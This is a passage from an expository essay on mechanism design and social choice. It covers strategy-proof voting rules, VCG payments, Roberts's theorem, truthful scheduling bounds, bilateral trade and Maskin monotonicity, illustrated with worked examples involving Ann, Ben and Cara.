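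Dasgupta and Maskin's *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule* (2020) gives a reason to prefer majority rule to the other members of the family. It combines strategy-proofness with the Pareto principle, equal treatment of voters, equal treatment of options, independence of irrelevant alternatives and decisiveness (roughly, that the rule picks a single winner). On any domain where some voting rule satisfies all of these, only majority rule does. The paper's version of strategy-proofness covers groups, but the result still holds if only arbitrarily small groups can manipulate. Moulin's rules usually violate equal treatment of options because of their fixed numbers, since a pair of 4s favours a park of 4 hectares. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the town has a reason to favour a particular size, such as that of its present park.

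Under majority rule, a voter may also gain by reporting a ranking outside the permitted domain. Suppose Ann ranks park sizes small, medium, large, Ben ranks them medium, large, small, and Cara ranks them large, medium, small. If all three vote truthfully, the medium park wins. If Cara instead reports large, small, medium, which is not single-peaked, the majorities form a cycle, and a tie-breaking rule may give her the large park. Kalai and Muller avoid this by counting only ballots that fit the known restriction. Dasgupta and Maskin show that an extension of majority rule can handle false rankings from outside the domain, provided that rankings within the domain never produce a majority cycle.

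### Dividing goods

Preferences over bundles of bread and wine are restricted too, but this restriction helps much less. Competitive markets, for example, are open to manipulation. In Serrano's example, Ann starts with 3 loaves and 9 bottles, and Ben with 9 loaves and 3 bottles. Each person's utility is loaves times bottles. If both are honest, the competitive allocation gives each of them 6 loaves and 6 bottles, for a utility of 36. If Ben pretends that his utility is loaves squared times bottles, the market price of bread rises, and he ends up with about 7.38 loaves and 5.33 bottles. His true utility is then about 39.4.

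The welfare function E*, which ranks allocations by the lowest fraction of the total stock that anyone finds as good as their own bundle, can also be manipulated. In the earlier example with ten loaves and ten bottles, Ann values a loaf at three bottles and Ben values a bottle at three loaves, so maximising E* gives Ann all the bread and Ben all the wine. If Ann understates her preference for bread by claiming to value a loaf and a bottle equally, her ten loaves appear to be worth only half the total stock to her. The planner then gives her two of Ben's bottles as well, which brings both reported fractions to 0.6.

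Dasgupta and colleagues prove that no efficient rule can avoid this problem for two people with the usual preferences, unless one person always gets everything. Hurwicz had proved a similar result in 1972 with the extra requirement that nobody end up worse off than they started. *Efficient and strategy-proof allocation mechanisms in economies with many goods* (Momi 2017) explains the method behind several later proofs. For any fixed report by Ben, there is a set of bundles Ann could get by changing her own report. Strategy-proofness means she always gets the bundle she likes best in this set. Efficiency means that her indifference curve must touch Ben's at that bundle. The edge of the set therefore follows one of Ben's indifference curves, and the same must hold with the roles reversed. Only a rule that always gives everything to the same person can meet both requirements for all preferences.

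Dasgupta and colleagues stated the result for any number of people, but their written proof covers only two, and the statement is false for three or more. Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein found a counterexample in 1981. In a version of it, Cara always gets nothing, and her reported taste for bread and wine determines whether Ann or Ben gets the entire stock. Nobody can gain by lying, because Cara gets nothing whatever she reports and Ann and Ben have no influence. The outcome is efficient because any change would hurt the person who has everything. Nobody is a dictator, since the recipient varies. The theorem for strict preferences does not apply because Cara is indifferent between the two outcomes.

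This exception does not help a planner who cares about distribution. Momi proved that if there are at least as many goods as people, every efficient and strategy-proof rule gives the entire stock to one person at each profile, though the recipient can differ between profiles. The condition on the number of goods later turned out to be unnecessary. A planner therefore cannot implement in dominant strategies any Paretian welfare function whose optimum always gives everyone something.

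A planner who gives up efficiency has better options. Suppose Ann has bread, Ben has wine, and they may trade only at a fixed rate of one loaf for one bottle. Each reports how much they want to trade, and the planner carries out the smaller amount. Since both like mixed bundles, their preferences over the amount traded are single-peaked, and honesty is a dominant strategy for the same reason as in the park example. The trade leaves nobody worse off. But if Ann wants to trade three loaves and Ben wants to trade five, the rule stops them at three, even though both might gain from a further trade at a rate slightly better for Ann.

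### When the outcome is a ranking

Some decisions require a whole ranking. For instance, a committee may have to rank job candidates before it knows how many will accept. Its members can then lie to influence the ranking. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not settle this case, because it requires every strict ordering of the outcomes to be admissible. If each strict ranking of three candidates is a separate outcome, there are six outcomes and 720 such orderings. It is more natural to assume that people want the social ranking to be close to their own.

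One measure of closeness is the Kemeny distance, the number of pairs that two strict rankings order differently. The ranking x, y, z is at distance one from y, x, z and distance three from z, y, x. A person can manipulate a rule in this sense if a false report produces a social ranking closer to their true ranking than a truthful report would.

Borda's rule fails even without an exact measure of distance. Suppose Ann ranks the projects bridge, library, park, and Ben ranks them library, bridge, park. The bridge and the library then tie at 5 points, and the park has 2. If Ann instead reports bridge, park, library, the bridge still has 5 points, the library has 4 and the park has 3, so the social ranking matches Ann's true ranking.

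A rule resists such lies if it ranks each pair separately and responds non-negatively to people's rankings of that pair. Ann then gets the best available result on every pair at once by being honest. Majority comparison meets these conditions on a single-peaked domain with an odd number of voters. On an unrestricted domain, Arrow's theorem implies that such a rule must be dictatorial if it also satisfies weak Pareto. Walter Bossert and Ton Storcken found a related impossibility in 1992 for rules that groups cannot manipulate in the Kemeny sense and that meet some further conditions.

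In 2014, Bossert and Yves Sprumont obtained positive results with a weaker definition of manipulation. A ranking is between two others if it agrees with them on every pair on which they agree. They count a false report as manipulation only if it moves the social ranking to one between the ranking an honest report would produce and the person's true ranking. Such a move is better for the person on some pairs and worse on none, so anyone who wants the social ranking to resemble their own should welcome it.

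Kemeny's rule is non-manipulable in this sense. It selects the ranking with the smallest total distance from the individual rankings and breaks ties using a fixed list of rankings. Let d be the distance between two rankings, and let D(r) be the total distance from r to the rankings of everyone but Ann. Suppose the rule selects r when Ann reports her true ranking A and r′ when she reports a false ranking B, and that r′ lies between r and A.

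1. Since r′ lies between r and A, d(r, A) = d(r, r′) + d(r′, A).
2. The rule selects r when Ann reports A, so D(r) + d(r, A) ≤ D(r′) + d(r′, A). It follows that D(r′) − D(r) ≥ d(r, r′).
3. The rule selects r′ when she reports B, so D(r′) + d(r′, B) ≤ D(r) + d(r, B). It follows that D(r′) − D(r) ≤ d(r, B) − d(r′, B), which is at most d(r, r′).
4. The two totals must therefore be equal in both cases. A fixed list cannot prefer r in one case and r′ in the other, so r and r′ are the same ranking.

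Kemeny's rule also satisfies weak Pareto, covers every profile of strict rankings and has no dictator, but it violates independence. The weaker definition still leaves some tempting lies. Suppose Ann ranks the projects bridge, library, park, and Ben ranks them park, bridge, library. The tie-breaking list begins with library, bridge, park, followed by Ben's ranking. If Ann is honest, three rankings tie for the smallest total distance, and the list selects Ben's, which disagrees with hers on two pairs of projects. If she reports library, bridge, park, all six rankings tie, and the list selects the ranking she reported, which disagrees with her true ranking on only one pair. A person who cares mainly about the number of disagreements would tell this lie, but it does not count as manipulation under the weaker definition because the new ranking puts the library above the bridge, while Ann's true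 ranking and the honest social ranking both put the bridge higher.

In the example, Ann swapped two neighbouring projects, and Kemeny's rule reversed the entire social ranking. This cannot happen under the rules with bounded response that Shin Sato studied in 2015. If one person swaps two neighbouring states, these rules either leave the social ranking unchanged or swap just one neighbouring pair in it.

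If a non-manipulable rule produces strict social rankings and satisfies bounded response, it also satisfies independence. Suppose Ann swaps a and b in her report, and society responds by swapping a different pair, c and d. Ann ranks c and d the same way in both reports, and the two social rankings differ only on that pair, so one agrees with her more than the other. Whenever her true report leads to the worse ranking, she can gain by sending the other report, even under Bossert and Sprumont's definition. A non-manipulable rule can therefore respond only by swapping a and b. The social ranking of any pair then changes only when somebody changes their ranking of that pair, which is independence. The converse requires a further condition to exclude perverse rules. For example, a rule that always reverses Ann's report satisfies independence but lets her gain by lying.

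By Arrow's theorem, a non-manipulable rule that satisfies bounded response and weak Pareto has a dictator when there are three or more states and the domain of strict preferences is unrestricted. Kemeny's rule avoids this result because it violates bounded response, since one small change in a report can reverse the whole social ranking.

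## Payments in money and the weighted sum of valuations

The median rule and Kemeny's rule use only people's rankings of the projects. A planner who can charge or pay people can also find out how much each project is worth to them. Suppose each resident's utility is their valuation of the chosen project, measured in money, plus any money they receive minus any they pay. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear. They imply that the most Ann would pay to get the bridge instead of the library does not depend on her wealth.

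With payments, a state consists of a project and an amount of money for each person. Everyone wants more money, so preferences are too restricted for the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to apply.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments

The residents' scores in the first example can serve as valuations in thousands of dollars. Ann and Ben each value the bridge at 6 and the library at 5, while Cara values the bridge at 0 and the library at 9. The library has the higher total, 19 to 12, but when the planner added up the reports, everyone exaggerated and the bridge won.

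The planner can prevent this with payments that make each person care about the total. Write vi(x) for the valuation of project x that person i reports. The planner selects the project x\* with the highest total and pays person i

pi = the sum of vj(x\*) over everyone except i, plus hi,

where hi is any amount that depends only on the other people's reports. Person i's utility is then their true valuation of x\*, plus the others' reported valuations of x\*, plus hi. Their report cannot change hi, so it matters only through the choice of x\*. If they report honestly, the planner selects the project that makes the rest of their utility as large as possible. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, even if the others lie. Theodore Groves published this scheme in 1973, and Baliga and Maskin (2003), in *Mechanism Design for the Environment*, derive it for communities that have to agree on reducing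 pollution.

These payments could be very expensive for the planner. The usual remedy is to set hi equal to minus the highest total that the others could get from any project. Nobody then receives money, and each person pays for the loss their report imposes on everyone else. Economists call this version the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, after Groves, Edward Clarke and William Vickrey. Vickrey had used the idea for auctions in 1961.

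| | Others' total for the bridge | Others' total for the library | Payment when the library wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Ben | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Cara | 12 | 10 | 2 |

Cara pays 2 because the town would build the bridge without her report. She ends up with 9 − 2 = 7. If she claimed to value the library at 1, the bridge would win and she would get nothing. If she exaggerated, she would still get the library and pay 2. Ann could get the bridge by reporting that it is worth 20 to her, but she would pay 14 − 6 = 8 for a project she values only 1 more than the library.

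The planner can also give each person a positive weight λi and each project a fixed bonus C(x), and select the project with the highest value of

λ1v1(x) + ... + λnvn(x) + C(x).

A rule of this form is an affine maximiser. To make honesty a dominant strategy, the planner adds the bonus to the other people's weighted valuations, divides the sum by λi, and pays person i the result plus hi. Person i's utility times λi then equals the planner's objective plus a constant. Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, give this proof for weighted sums without bonuses. In the example, a bonus of 10 would make the bridge win by 22 to 19.

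### Roberts's theorem

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that if valuations are unrestricted, payments can make honesty a dominant strategy only if the rule is an affine maximiser, with weights that are non-negative and not all zero. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (Mishra and Sen, 2018) states the theorem for a finite set of at least three alternatives, assuming that each person's valuations can be any real numbers and that the rule selects each alternative at some profile.

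A dictatorship is an affine maximiser that gives one person all the weight. Without payments, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves only dictatorship. Payments allow the planner to give weight to everyone.

The theorem fails with only two alternatives. Majority voting is then strategy-proof, but it is not an affine maximiser because it ignores the size of people's valuations.

### From incentives to an ordering

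Mishra and Sen first prove the theorem for neutral rules, which treat all alternatives alike. Neutrality would suit a city planner who can build an opera house, a school or a park and has no preference among them.

The first step of the proof is that, if the other reports stay the same, Ann's payment can depend on her own report only through the project selected. Otherwise two of her reports would lead to the same project with different payments, and she would always send the one that left her with more money. If a change in her report then moves the outcome from the bridge to the library, honesty must be best for her both before and after the change, so her reported value for the library cannot have fallen relative to her reported value for the bridge. Therefore, if everyone's valuation of the selected project rises by more than their valuation of any other, the rule must still select it.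 Roberts called this condition positive association of differences.

The next step is to use the rule's choices to rank utility vectors, such as (6, 6, 0) for the bridge and (5, 5, 9) for the library. To deal with ties, a project counts as chosen if the rule would select it after any increase, however small, in everyone's valuation of it. A vector u ranks above v if, at some profile, a project that gives u is chosen and a project that gives v is not.

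1. The ranking is consistent. Positive association ensures that the valuations of other projects do not affect the comparison of u and v. Neutrality ensures that it does not matter which projects give u and v.
2. It is complete. At a profile where every project gives either u or v, and both occur, at least one project is chosen.
3. It is transitive. Suppose u ranks above v, and v above w. At a profile where every project gives one of these vectors, and all three occur, no project with v or w can be chosen. A project with u must be, so u ranks above w.

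The ranking also has three useful properties:

- Weak Pareto: start with a profile where every project gives v, and raise everyone's valuation of the selected project so that it gives u. By positive association, the rule still selects it, even if another project then improves slightly. So u ranks above v.
- Invariance: adding 10 to all of Ann's valuations and 3 to all of Ben's does not change how much more anyone values one project than another. The rule's choices stay the same, so adding the same vector to both u and v does not affect their ranking.
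- Continuity: if a sequence of vectors all rank at least as high as u, so does the vector they approach, and likewise for vectors that rank no higher than u.

These properties imply a weighted sum. Suppose u and v both rank at least as high as w, but w ranks above their midpoint m. Then u ranks above m. Adding half of v − u to both vectors turns u into m and m into v, so by invariance m ranks above v. This contradicts the assumption that v ranks at least as high as w, which ranks above m. So m must rank at least as high as w.

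With continuity, this makes the set of vectors at least as good as w convex, so it contains the line segment between any two of its members. By the same argument, the set of vectors no better than w is also convex. The boundary between two convex sets is flat, so the vectors that tie with w form a straight line for two people and a plane for three. All the vectors on each boundary have the same weighted sum. Weak Pareto rules out negative weights, and invariance makes all the boundaries parallel, so the same weights apply everywhere. If the rule also treats people alike, the weights are equal and the rule maximises the unweighted sum.

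A rule that favours some projects does not rank utility vectors in this way. Suppose the town adds up the three residents' valuations and gives the bridge a bonus of 6. If everyone values the bridge at 1 and the library at 2, the bridge wins by 9 to 6. If everyone instead values the bridge at 2 and the library at 1, the bridge wins by 12 to 3. The rule chooses (1, 1, 1) over (2, 2, 2) in the first case and does the reverse in the second, so its choices do not show which vector is better.

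Mishra and Sen remove the bonus before applying their result. They start with everyone valuing every project at zero, so that the bridge wins, and find how much everyone would have to value each of the other projects for it to tie with the bridge. In the example, this is 2 for both the library and the park. Adding 2 to everyone's valuations of those two projects before applying the rule gives a neutral rule, which therefore maximises a weighted sum of valuations. Reversing the adjustment gives the constants C(x).

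### Incentives and comparability

In the theory of welfare comparisons, the sum followed from assuming that an observer can compare people's gains and losses but not their levels of utility. The observer must therefore ignore any constant added to a person's utilities, even if the constant differs from person to person. A planner who relies on dominant strategies must also ignore these constants, because they do not affect behaviour. If Ann's valuation of every project rises by 10, she will still pay the same amount to replace one project with another.

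The planner may know that Ben is worse off than Ann whichever project the town builds. She can use that knowledge to give Ben a larger weight in advance, but she can't learn it from a mechanism of this kind.

The other step in the proof of Roberts's theorem also has a counterpart in welfare theory, where independence and Pareto indifference reduced the ranking of states to one ordering of utility vectors. In Roberts's theorem, independence comes from requiring dominant strategies, and neutrality takes the place of Pareto indifference. But the common unit comes from the payments. It measures how much people will pay for a project, and a dollar may not do each of them the same amount of good.

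### When valuations have limits

Roberts's theorem can fail if valuations are bounded. Mishra and Sen present an example by Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn and Benny Moldovanu with two people (here Ann and Ben), three alternatives (here the park, the bridge and the library) and valuations between 0 and 1. The rule selects the library if Ann values it at least 0.5 more than the bridge and Ben values the bridge at least 0.5 more than the library. Otherwise, the rule subtracts 1.5 from the park's total valuation and selects the project with the highest total.

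| Ann: bridge, library | Ben: bridge, library | Totals: bridge, library | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.2, 0.8 | Bridge |
| 0.2, 0.75 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.1, 0.85 | Library |

Truthful reporting can still be a dominant strategy. To move the outcome from the bridge to the library, Ann pays the smaller of Ben's loss and 0.5. In the second row, she pays 0.5 for a gain of 0.55. Ben cannot change the outcome once Ann values the library 0.5 more than the bridge, so he gains nothing by lying. Otherwise, he faces the usual VCG price.

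This rule is not an affine maximiser. Outside the exception, its choices between the bridge and the library fit only equal weights and equal bonuses, which would select the bridge in the second row. When the exception applies, the park can never win, because its total after the penalty is below 0.5 and Ann alone values the library at more than 0.5. The exception is possible because the planner is then in effect choosing between two projects, and many rules besides affine maximisers are strategy-proof in that case.

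Mishra and Sen show that the weighted-sum result still holds for neutral rules when valuations are bounded, provided that each person's valuations can be any numbers in some open interval that is the same for every alternative. Auctions do not meet this condition, since a buyer who gets nothing always has a valuation of zero.

### Maximin and payments

Payments do not help a planner who wants to maximise the lowest valuation. Suppose Ben values the bridge at 4 and the library at 6, and Ann has one of two possible sets of valuations.

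| Ann's valuations: bridge, library | Lowest valuation with the bridge | Lowest valuation with the library | Maximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1 | 4 | 1 | Bridge |
| 11, 5 | 4 | 5 | Library |

Let PB and PL be the payments Ann receives if the planner selects the bridge or the library, given Ben's report. For honesty to be a dominant strategy, both of these must hold:

- With valuations of 5 and 1, Ann must not gain by getting the library: 5 + PB ≥ 1 + PL, so PL − PB is at most 4.
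- With valuations of 11 and 5, she must not gain by getting the bridge: 5 + PL ≥ 11 + PB, so PL − PB is at least 6.

No payments satisfy both conditions. Ann's preference for the bridge is stronger in the second row, yet maximin switches to the library because her valuation of the library has risen from 1 to 5, above Ben's valuation of 4 for the bridge. The contradiction arises with only two projects and two possible reports, so it does not depend on the assumptions of Roberts's theorem.

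### How far a mechanism can miss

A planner might settle for an outcome that is close to the best possible for the worst-off person. Nisan and Ronen asked how close a truthful mechanism can get when a planner assigns tasks to n machines. Each machine's owner knows how long each task would take on it, and the owner's valuation is minus the machine's total working time. The planner wants the last machine to finish as early as possible, which is equivalent to making the lowest valuation as high as possible, ignoring payments.

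The VCG mechanism minimises total work by giving each task to the fastest machine. *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) shows that this can be very bad for one owner. Suppose ten tasks each take 60 minutes on Ann's machine and 61 minutes on each of nine others. VCG gives Ann all ten tasks, which take 600 minutes, although giving one task to each machine would finish them all in 61.

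With n machines, the finishing time under VCG is at most n times the best possible. It cannot exceed the total work, which VCG minimizes, and in any schedule some machine must do at least 1/n of that minimum. Nisan and Ronen proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a ratio below 2, and conjectured that none can guarantee a ratio below n. For about two decades, the best general lower bound was a constant no higher than 3. In *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) proved that the conjecture holds, even for a planner with unlimited computing power.

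Their proof uses tasks that only two machines can do in a reasonable time. For each such task, truthfulness implies a threshold. If the other reports stay the same, Ann gets the task when her reported time is below the threshold, and the other machine gets it when her time is above. For any mechanism with a bounded ratio, the proof finds a machine, say Ann's, that shares one task with each of the n − 1 others, and for which the following hold almost exactly:

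- Each of the other machines would need time z for the task it shares with Ann's.
- Ann's thresholds for these tasks add up to at least (n − 1)z.
- Ann still gets every task when her times all rise to just below their thresholds.

The last property needs its own proof because a threshold describes a change in only one of Ann's times. Together, the properties mean that Ann works for about (n − 1)z when the other machines could have finished everything in z. Adding a task of length z that only Ann can do raises her total to about nz, while the best schedule still takes z.

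Randomisation can roughly halve this ratio. Three papers from November 2026 prove that no mechanism that makes honesty best on average over its random choices can guarantee an expected ratio below (n + 1)/2. They are *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026), *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) and the paper by Li. Li's paper also gives a mechanism that achieves (n + 1)/2 for seven or more machines.

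Li explains the number with a similar set of tasks, each taking one hour. Ann's machine can do all of them. No other machine can do the first task, and one other machine can also do each of the remaining tasks, a different machine for each. A rule that treats machines alike and assigns each task without looking at the rest gives Ann each of these remaining tasks with probability one half. She then expects to work 1 + (n − 1)/2 = (n + 1)/2 hours, while the best schedule takes one. The hard part is showing that looking at all the tasks together does not help, which Li does by averaging any truthful mechanism with a bounded ratio into one whose probabilities for each task depend only on that task. Wang and colleagues instead limit how many tasks can jointly influence an assignment. Anastasiadis and colleagues show that the bound also holds if a task can be split between machines, and that it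 is then the best possible ratio.

The problem is much easier if each owner has only one number to report. Suppose everyone knows the size of each task, but only the owner of a machine knows its speed. Aaron Archer and Éva Tardos showed that a truthful mechanism can then achieve the earliest possible finishing time. For truthfulness, it is enough that a machine never gets more work by becoming slower.

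To see why the best schedule can satisfy this, suppose Ann's machine slows down. If the old schedule still finishes no later than before, it is still optimal, and a fixed tie-breaking list keeps it. Otherwise Ann's machine is now the last to finish in the old schedule. The new best schedule must finish no later than the old one would now, so it cannot give her more work. Finding the best schedule may take too long in practice, but *A deterministic truthful PTAS for scheduling related machines* (Christodoulou and Kovács, 2009) gives a truthful mechanism that gets as close to the best schedule as the planner likes in a reasonable time. The large losses in the general problem therefore come from combining a worst-off objective with owners who can misreport every task separately.

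### Money that has to leave the town

Even maximising the sum costs the residents money, because the planner cannot simply return Cara's payment of 2 to them. If the planner split it between Ann and Ben, Ann could gain by reporting that the bridge is worth 12 to her instead of 6. The library would still win, by 19 to 18, but Cara's payment would rise to 8 and Ann's share from 1 to 4.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that this problem is general. According to Baliga and Maskin, Green and Laffont's results imply that Groves payments are essentially the only ones that make honesty a dominant strategy when the decision maximises the sum, and that no version of these payments always sums to zero. The town therefore chooses the right project, but the outcome is usually inefficient because Cara would be better off with the library and no payment, and nobody else would be worse off.

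In 1979, Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, balanced the budget by requiring honesty only in a Bayesian equilibrium, where it has to be each person's best choice on average, given the probabilities of the other people's valuations and the expectation that they will be honest. Each person receives the others' average total valuation given that person's report, instead of their actual total. Since this amount depends only on that person's report, the planner can collect it from the others in equal shares without affecting their incentives.

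Suppose Ann owns a painting that Ben may buy. Her value a and his value b are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An efficient mechanism gives Ben the painting whenever b is greater than a. If Ben reports b, Ann keeps the painting when a exceeds b, which is worth (1 − b²)/2 to her on average. Ben receives that amount from Ann. By the same reasoning, Ann receives (1 − a²)/2 from Ben, so on balance he pays her (b² − a²)/2. If he reports r instead of b, his average utility is br − r²/2 + 1/6, which is highest at r = b.

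This repair requires the planner, Ann and Ben to know the probabilities. Baliga and Maskin add that the mechanism can have other equilibria. The mechanism can also leave people worse off than if they had stayed away. If Ann's value is 1, she never sells the painting but pays Ben an average of 1/3, so she would refuse to take part.

### Trade between people who can refuse

Changing the payments cannot solve Ann's problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a buyer and a seller with independent values. If the ranges of these values overlap and every value in them has positive probability density, no mechanism can satisfy all of the following:

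- Honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium.
- Each trader, knowing their own value, expects to gain or at least break even.
- Trade takes place whenever the buyer's value is higher.
- Nobody outside the trade provides a subsidy.

In the painting example, if Ben's value were slightly higher, he could still report the lower value and keep the difference whenever he got the painting. His expected gain must therefore rise with his value at a rate equal to his probability of trading. With efficient trade this probability is b, so his expected gain must be at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all his possible values. Ann's probability of selling is 1 − a, so her expected gain must be at least (1 − a)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together they need 1/3 on average, but trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to provide the other 1/6.

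Without a subsidy, the best mechanism gives Ben the painting only if his value exceeds Ann's by at least 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64, or about 84% of the efficient 1/6. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already studied a simple game that achieves this. Each trader names a price, and if Ben's is higher they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium Ann asks for 2a/3 + 1/4 and Ben offers 2b/3 + 1/12. If her value is 0.5 and his is 0.7, she asks for about 0.58 and he offers 0.55, so they don't trade even though he values the painting more. A fixed price of 1/2, which either can refuse, gives both traders a dominant strategy but an average gain of only 1/8.

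The theorem requires values to be spread over a range. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's can only be 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade.

A government can avoid the problem by making people take part, and it may have to do so for public goods. Suppose ten communities each get a benefit of 2√r when total pollution falls by r units, and each unit of reduction costs 1. A community acting alone would reduce pollution by 1 unit, but the efficient total is 100. If all ten share the cost equally, each gains 20 − 10 = 10. If one stays out, the other nine would reduce pollution by 81 units, and the outsider would gain 18 without paying anything. Baliga and Maskin use a model of this kind to argue that voluntary agreements fail and that an authority has to compel participation.

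### Money valuations and social welfare

A Bergson–Samuelson function ranks complete states, including how much money everyone has after the payments, whereas an affine maximiser ranks only the projects. Suppose Ann values the bridge at 10, Ben values the library at 9, and neither values the other project. VCG builds the bridge, which maximises the sum of valuations, and charges Ann 9. If that money leaves the town, Ann ends up with 1 and Ben with 0. Always building the library, without asking or charging anyone, would have given Ben 9, for a total utility of 9 instead of 1.

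Adding up money valuations also counts a dollar equally for rich and poor. Suppose Ann is rich and would pay $900 for the bridge, while Cara is poor and would pay $300 for the library. The bridge has the higher total. Measuring both people's utility in dollars is a choice of scale, like the choice of utility functions behind any W. An observer who thinks a dollar does Cara four times as much good as it does Ann would multiply Cara's 300 by four, compare 1,200 with Ann's 900, and choose the library.

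The planner can follow this observer by giving Cara a weight of 4, if the weight depends on something the planner already knows. But if money can change hands, the library is wasteful, because Ann could pay Cara $600 to accept the bridge and both would prefer that. Baliga and Maskin point out that with quasi-linear preferences, efficiency requires equal weights. Even an observer who cares only about the person who ends up worst off would build the bridge if she could then move money freely, and her concern for Cara would affect only the transfers.

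This defence of the plain sum is good only if the transfers take place. VCG charges Ann $300 and gives Cara nothing, so Cara's compensation is as hypothetical as it was for Hicks and Kaldor. The planner can add transfers based on known facts, such as recorded incomes, without affecting anyone's report, but she can't promise to cover Cara's reported loss from the bridge, because Cara would then exaggerate it.

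Quasi-linear utility is a doubtful assumption when the amounts are large, since what poor people would pay depends on what they have. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends Roberts's theorem to a class of preferences that are not quasi-linear, for mechanisms that never pay anyone and never leave anyone worse off for taking part. The rule must still maximise a weighted sum of what people are willing to pay, plus a constant for each alternative. Dropping quasi-linearity therefore does not let the planner observe welfare directly. The gap between willingness to pay and welfare matters little for a footbridge that would cost each household a few dollars, but for a road that would take the homes of people with no savings, the sum of money valuations could rank the road first mainly because its supporters are rich.

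## Nash equilibrium and Maskin monotonicity

A mechanism with dominant strategies works even if Ann knows nothing about her neighbours. In a small town she may know their preferences well, and a planner who does not can try to use her knowledge. Theorists then predict behaviour with Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own message. *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin 1998), which had circulated since 1977, showed almost exactly which rules a planner can fully implement in Nash equilibrium.

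The central condition, Maskin monotonicity, requires a rule that selects a state to keep selecting it when preferences change, as long as the state has not fallen in anyone's ranking. A state has not fallen in a person's ranking if every state that was no better for that person is still no better.

### Why monotonicity is necessary

Maskin and Sjöström give a proof that takes only a few lines:

1. Suppose the planner fully implements a rule that selects a at some profile. Some equilibrium then leads to a. By changing her own message, Ann can reach only states that she likes no better than a, and the same holds for everyone else.
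2. Let preferences change without a falling in anyone's ranking. The states that each person can reach are still no better for that person than a.
3. The same messages are therefore still an equilibrium, and they still lead to a. Full implementation allows only equilibrium outcomes that the rule selects, so the rule must select a at the new profile.

The judgement of Solomon violates Maskin monotonicity. Suppose the first woman would rather give the baby up than have it cut, so Solomon gives it to her. If the two women swap attitudes, this outcome remains the first woman's favourite and rises from last to second place in the other's ranking. Monotonicity requires Solomon to keep choosing it because it has fallen in neither ranking, but he now gives the baby to the second woman. Therefore, even though both women know the truth, no mechanism whose only outcomes are giving the baby to either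 woman or cutting it can implement his choices in Nash equilibrium.

Weak implementation helps only if the rule selects several states, because the planner can then discard some of them. The reduced rule must still be monotonic. Maskin and Sjöström test whether this is possible by keeping a state at a profile only if the rule also selects it at every profile that preferences could move to without the state falling relative to any other state in anyone's ranking. If this leaves no state at some profile, even weak implementation is impossible.

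### Maskin's mechanism

With three or more people, monotonicity is nearly sufficient for full implementation. Maskin proved that a planner can fully implement any monotonic rule that satisfies no veto power, meaning the rule selects a state whenever everyone, or everyone but one person, ranks it first. This extra condition has no effect in most economic settings, where, for example, two people who each want all the bread never rank the same allocation first.

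The proof constructs a mechanism. Each person names a state, a complete preference profile and a whole number from 1 to n, where n is the number of people. The outcome depends on how far they agree:

- If everyone names the same state and profile, and the rule selects that state at that profile, the planner carries it out.
- If exactly one person dissents from such a consensus, the planner looks up the dissenter's preferences in the profile that the others named. The dissenter gets the state they asked for if, by those preferences, it is no better for them than the agreed state. Otherwise the agreed state stands.
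- In all other cases, the planner adds up the numbers and divides by n. The remainder picks one person, who gets the state they named.

Truthful reporting is a Nash equilibrium. If everyone reports the true preference profile and the same state that the rule selects for it, anyone who deviates alone can get only states that are no better for them.

The second part of the mechanism deals with false agreement. Suppose all three residents name a false profile and a state a. Ann can break this agreement by asking for a state that is no better for her than a under the false profile but better under her true preferences. If no resident has such a state, then a has not fallen in anyone's ranking between the false profile and the true one. By monotonicity, a is also a correct choice at the true profile, so the false agreement still leads to a correct outcome.

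The third part removes equilibria based on disagreement. With three residents, a remainder of 1 might pick Ann, 2 Ben and 0 Cara. Each can choose a number that selects them, whatever the others write. When the residents disagree, at least two can trigger this contest and win it. Their messages can therefore be an equilibrium only if the outcome is already the favourite state of both, and the no-veto-power condition then ensures that the rule selects that state.

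Theorists call contests like this integer games, and many find them unconvincing. The version in which the highest number wins removes bad outcomes because it usually has no equilibrium, but without an equilibrium, theorists can't predict what people would do if they ended up in the contest. Maskin and Sjöström show that the version with remainders can have bad equilibria in which people choose their messages at random. Maskin later removed these equilibria by using unlimited numbers and more complicated messages.

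The mechanism also requires a great deal of information, though Tatsuyoshi Saijo showed in 1988 that each person need report only their own preferences and one neighbour's. Maskin and Sjöström accept that such mechanisms are not "realistic", but use them to show which rules can be implemented. A planner with a particular rule in mind would look for a simpler mechanism.

A more basic doubt is whether people would reach a Nash equilibrium at all. Maskin (2011) argues in *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design* that the concept's usual drawbacks are much less serious in mechanism design than in most other applications of game theory. One reason to agree is that the planner designs the game and can explain it to the players. The assumption that people know one another's preferences may also matter less than it seems. In repeated experiments that Vernon Smith described in 1979, players who did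 not know the others' payoffs seemed more likely to reach an equilibrium than players who did.

With only two people, the planner cannot tell which of two conflicting reports is the dissent. If all strict orderings are possible, every weakly Pareto-optimal rule that she can implement for two people is dictatorial. Implementation is easier in exchange economies, because the planner can threaten to leave both people with nothing.

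### Which welfare rules pass

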